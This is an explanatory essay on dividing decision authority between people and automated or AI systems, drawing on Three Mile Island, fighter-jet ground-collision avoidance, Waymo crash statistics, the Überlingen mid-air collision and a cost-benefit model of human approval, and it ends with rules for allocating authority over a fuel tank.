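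1. Some hazards develop faster than people can respond.
2. People make mistakes too.
3. A human veto can block a correct action.
4. Some automatic systems do better alone.

Defenders of human authority can answer the objection that people react too slowly by having people set the limits beforehand. This is sensible, but it means accepting that the machine acts alone when the hazard arrives.

Human mistakes are usually local, whereas a fault in an AI model can affect every machine that runs it. A bad software update, for example, could endanger a whole fleet of vehicles. But one correction can fix the whole fleet, and a company can limit the damage by updating a few machines first. Having a person approve each action would be a slow and expensive way to catch a fault that all the machines share.

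The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, shows the harm that can follow when people mistakenly override an automatic safety system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. Emergency pumps started automatically. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, and the indirect reading stayed high throughout. The operators believed there was too much water and shut the pumps off, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

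Better instruments might have prevented that mistake, so the accident does not show that operators should have no veto. Operators do need accurate information to use a veto well, as the accident shows. An operator who distrusts an AI because of a faulty gauge can override a correct action and cause an accident.

The claim that some systems do better alone depends on evidence, and the two best-known examples are fighter aircraft and driverless taxis.

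### Pulling up without the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. It uses conventional software rather than a learned model. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory says that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. These figures come from the laboratory whose programme produced the system, but individual rescues are well documented. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a cockpit video of one.

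A simple calculation shows why the system does not ask for approval. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 200 metres a second and can accelerate upwards at 40 metres per second squared. Before it levels off, it loses

200² ÷ (2 × 40) = 500 metres.

If the aircraft is 1,000 metres above the ground, the pull-up must begin within 2.5 seconds. An alert pilot might react in time, but an unconscious pilot can't approve the pull-up.

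Auto GCAS acts so late that it should rarely interfere with a manoeuvre the pilot intends. Defence Blog reports that it also has a pilot override, so a conscious pilot keeps the final say, and the system acts when the pilot does nothing. Auto GCAS is therefore a strong argument against requiring the pilot's approval before the system acts, but a weak argument against letting the pilot veto it.

In a similar case in civil aviation, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado on 20 December 2025, and its Garmin Autoland system took control. The pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but they chose to leave the system engaged, and it landed the aircraft. AIN (2026) reports that this was Autoland's first activation in service.

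Automatic control is not always necessary, however. NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, credits terrain warning systems with a 98% fall in airline incidents of this kind over two decades, and these systems leave the manoeuvre to the pilots. The figure compares two periods, so better training and navigation may explain part of the fall. Airliners descend more gently than fighters and have a second pilot, so someone usually has time to act on a warning.

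### Waymo's safety record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent, with about 3 compared with the roughly 58 that average local drivers would have had over the same distance.

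The company calculated these figures itself, but independent research reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to police. The second figure varied from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and estimated that only 22% of the 736 they examined, from several companies, would have been.

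The main criticism is that the comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers as well as people in old cars. A careful driver in a new car might do much better than 3.77. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on current traffic, and that nobody has reliable figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

If impaired and inattentive drivers caused half of all human injury crashes while driving hardly any miles, the remaining drivers would have about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be almost two-thirds lower. Insurance claims help answer the point about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million miles, conducted by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general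 and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

Zipper collects several other criticisms.

| Criticism | How much it weakens the result |
|---|---|
| Waymo mostly drives on slow city streets | Little, because Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways |
| About half of its California miles are without passengers | Somewhat, but injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93% and those involving cyclists by 86%, and these don't depend on passengers |
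| Remote workers help the cars | The record belongs to the cars and the workers together |
| A software update could suddenly make the cars worse | The average has held steady so far, but a single bad update remains possible |
| There are too few miles to judge deaths | This is correct, as Waymo accepts |

Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after each major software change. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, close to the current 82%, so the updates since then have not made the overall record worse. But in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars were driving past stopped school buses, and a fault like that can go unnoticed in an average over many millions of miles.

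Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles by the time of Zipper's article, though it was not directly responsible for either. American drivers average about one death per 80 million miles. With only two fatal crashes, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from one in 18 million miles to one in 525 million, so its rate could be much higher or much lower than that of human drivers. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

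There is strong evidence that these cars cause fewer injuries even without a driver ready to take over, but the San Francisco power cut showed that they still need people.

### When a person and a machine disagree

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, describes a conflict between an air traffic controller and an automatic system called TCAS. When two aircraft come too close, TCAS advises one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the pilots have to carry out the manoeuvre.

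The timeline combines the official report with an account by Learmount, an aviation journalist.

| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds | TCAS warns the Boeing's crew of traffic |
| 43 seconds | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 seconds | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
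| 22 seconds | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 seconds | The Boeing's crew reports its descent to the controller |
| 8 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

One of the Tupolev's pilots said that TCAS was telling them to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They continued to descend, and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. If the Boeing had stayed at its original 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The crews might have avoided the collision if both had followed the same source, whether TCAS or the controller.

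The international regulations on TCAS did not make clear whether pilots should follow it or the controller, and BFU found them incomplete and partly contradictory. According to Albright's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, US rules already told pilots to follow TCAS, while the international ones did not address the question. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people missed each other by 35 feet after a trainee controller's instruction contradicted TCAS.

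When two machines coordinate their actions, a person who overrules one can make the other's correct action dangerous. This could also happen if a tank's AI and a pipeline's AI agreed to reduce the flow together and an operator overruled only one of them. Human authority in general is too simple an explanation, though. The Boeing's pilots also had the final say and used it to follow the machine, and the controller was working alone at night because the Swiss air traffic service had for years tolerated a colleague resting during quiet periods.

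A rule about whether a person or an automated system takes precedence has to reflect which has better information. TCAS had fresher data on the two aircraft than the controller, who did not hear of the Boeing's descent until 13 seconds before the collision. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* describes an MIT simulation of a later collision near Washington. In the simulation, TCAS and the pilots' own procedures did not consistently keep the aircraft apart, and only a newer automatic advisory system did.

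### When approval is worth its cost

A person who approves actions will stop some harmful ones, but will also delay good ones and wrongly block a few. Approval is worthwhile if

p·s·C > (1 − p)·f·c + d.

Here p is the chance that a proposed action is harmful, s is the share of harmful actions the person catches, and C is the loss from a harmful action. On the other side of the comparison, f is the share of good actions the person wrongly blocks, c is the loss from blocking one, and d is the loss from the delay.

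Suppose 1% of actions are harmful, each would cause a loss of 1,000, and the person catches half of them. The person also blocks 5% of good actions, with a loss of 20 each, and every review adds a loss of 1 from delay. Per action, review prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5 and causes an average loss of 0.99 × 0.05 × 20 + 1, or about 2, so requiring approval helps. In the table, one or two of these numbers change at a time.

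| Harmful actions | Share caught | Cost of a harmful action | Benefit of approval | Cost of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 2 |

If an AI is wrong once in 10,000 actions, having a person approve each action is a waste of effort unless a mistake would be extremely harmful. Even then, approval does little to prevent harm if the reviewer catches only one harmful action in 100, which is plausible for someone who has approved thousands of good ones in a row.

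The last row shows the effect of an independent trip. If a harmful action would cost 1,000,000 but the trip stops 99 of every 100 such actions, the average cost falls to 10,000 and human approval no longer saves more than it costs. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on hazards that no trip covers.

Selecting which actions to review can also change the answer. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of all actions, and these include 80% of the harmful ones. If 0.01% of all actions are harmful, the proportion among the flagged ones is

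0.0001 × 0.8 ÷ 0.01 = 0.8%.

If each harmful action costs 1,000, reviewing only flagged actions has a benefit of 4 and a cost of 2 per action. Reviewing every action has the same cost per action but a benefit of 0.05.

The calculation is most useful for ordinary decisions. For a rare disaster, nobody knows p accurately, and a tenfold error can reverse the result. The owner may also care about more than the average outcome, since one explosion could kill people and end the business. Both are reasons to review too much rather than too little when an action could be catastrophic and the process can safely wait.

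### What rapid progress in AI changes

A better AI proposes fewer harmful actions, which weakens the case for requiring human approval. But an AI that usually gets a task right may not get it right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting mugs in a picture, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The chance that a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each (16 answers) averaged 85.8%.

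The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter measure. If its errors were spread at random, the stricter score would be about 70% (0.978¹⁶). The actual score is higher because the model tends to get the same questions wrong repeatedly. Engineers can find such situations in testing and exclude them from the operating envelope. This pattern is another reason not to rely on a model to check its own answers.

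People are not perfectly consistent either. On the original question in each group, individual human testers were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. The selection of questions skews both scores somewhat, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and only groups whose original question at least three of four people had solved.

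People did worst on logic, while models did worst on images, so a human reviewer may catch mistakes that a second model would share. Visual errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Models are more consistent with numbers, which make up most of a plant AI's input. On the 16-answer measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on mathematical and rule-following questions and 90.2% on vision questions. However, the questions were short and did not test plant control.

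Progress also changes the other numbers in the trade-off. Owners will probably give better models more important work, so a harmful action may do more damage. Reviewers who see fewer mistakes will catch a smaller share of them. Frequent new versions also leave less time to build a track record for each one.

If AI eventually recognises unfamiliar situations better than people do, the argument that people can catch its failures will be much weaker. The case for human authority would then rest mainly on the need for someone to be answerable and on the danger of one fault affecting many machines. For both reasons, people would still need to be able to limit, suspend or replace the AI, but they would not need to approve individual actions.

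### Who is answerable

Requiring a person's approval can make responsibility look clearer than it is. Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it.

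After Three Mile Island, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made serious mistakes, but managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged equipment that started the accident, and designers had left out an important reading. Elish sees the same danger of putting too much blame on the operator in the Uber crash in Tempe. The safety driver was distracted and bears some of the blame, but Uber's decisions had left the car dependent on one person's attention.

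An operator should be held responsible only for decisions that the operator had the information, time and authority to make differently. If the tank's AI orders full inflow at 9.4 metres and the operator has 20 seconds to recognise the mistake, the fault lies mainly with the people who chose the alarm level, accepted the AI and tested the trip. Holding those people responsible is also more useful, because they can change the design.

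Investigators need records to apply this principle. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend recording the evidence behind every action, the AI's uncertainty at the time and the rule that authorised it. They also recommend keeping the power to authorise actions outside the model. In the tank example, investigators could use such a record to tell whether the operator ignored a clear warning or approved a command that looked normal on every available display.

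### Rules for allocating authority

Between approving everything and approving nothing, an owner can allocate authority by consequence, by time available or by proven record.

Allocating authority by consequence means that people use their limited attention to approve the actions that could do the most harm. However, the most dangerous situations often leave the least time to wait for approval.

A rule based on time lets the machine act when people are too slow, as the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does. But the need for speed alone is a poor reason to trust an AI, since a fast process may need a simple automatic shutdown rather than a learned controller. The time available can also change without anyone noticing, as when a second pump halves it.

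The third approach gives an AI more freedom as evidence of its good performance accumulates. The AI can start by only giving advice. The weakness of this approach is that rare harms take a lot of evidence to assess. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 10,000 is harmful, an engineer needs about 30,000 independent actions without a harmful one. At ten deliveries a day, that takes about eight years. The AI sends 30,000 valve commands in under nine hours, but most are so similar that they provide little independent evidence. An update or a new type of fuel can also make much of the record irrelevant.

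The three rules work better together. The time available determines whether a person can approve an action, the consequences determine whether approval is worthwhile, and the record determines how wide the AI's operating envelope can be. Sharma and Pursiainen reach a similar position using ISO/IEC TS 8200, a specification on the controllability of AI. They accept more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time, and they leave decisions with grave consequences to people. The table applies the three rules to the tank.

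| Decision | Time to decide | Possible harm | Final say | Mainly answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the valve at 9.5 metres | Seconds | Overflow and fire | The trip | The owner, for its design and testing |
| Adjust the inflow during a delivery | One second | Small within the envelope | The AI, with an operator override to reduce or stop the flow | The engineer who approved the envelope |
| Start a delivery | Minutes | Wrong fuel in the tank | The operator | The operator, if the displays were correct |
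| Restart after a trip | Hours | A second overfill | A named supervisor | The supervisor |
| Load a new version of the AI | Weeks | Months of bad commands | An engineer, after testing | The engineer and the supplier |

The owner also has to decide in advance what happens when instructions conflict. To prevent an overfill, the instruction that leads to less inflow should take priority, whether it comes from the operator, the AI or the trip. The valve therefore shuts if the trip orders it shut while the operator orders it open, or if the operator calls for no fuel while the AI calls for more.

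That rule works because the tank has a clear safe direction. For a reactor that needs cooling, the safe direction is to keep the pumps running, so an instruction to do that should normally take priority, and turning them off should require two people with independent readings of the water level. When two aircraft are on a collision course, no direction is safe for one crew to choose alone, so both crews need to follow instructions from a single source.
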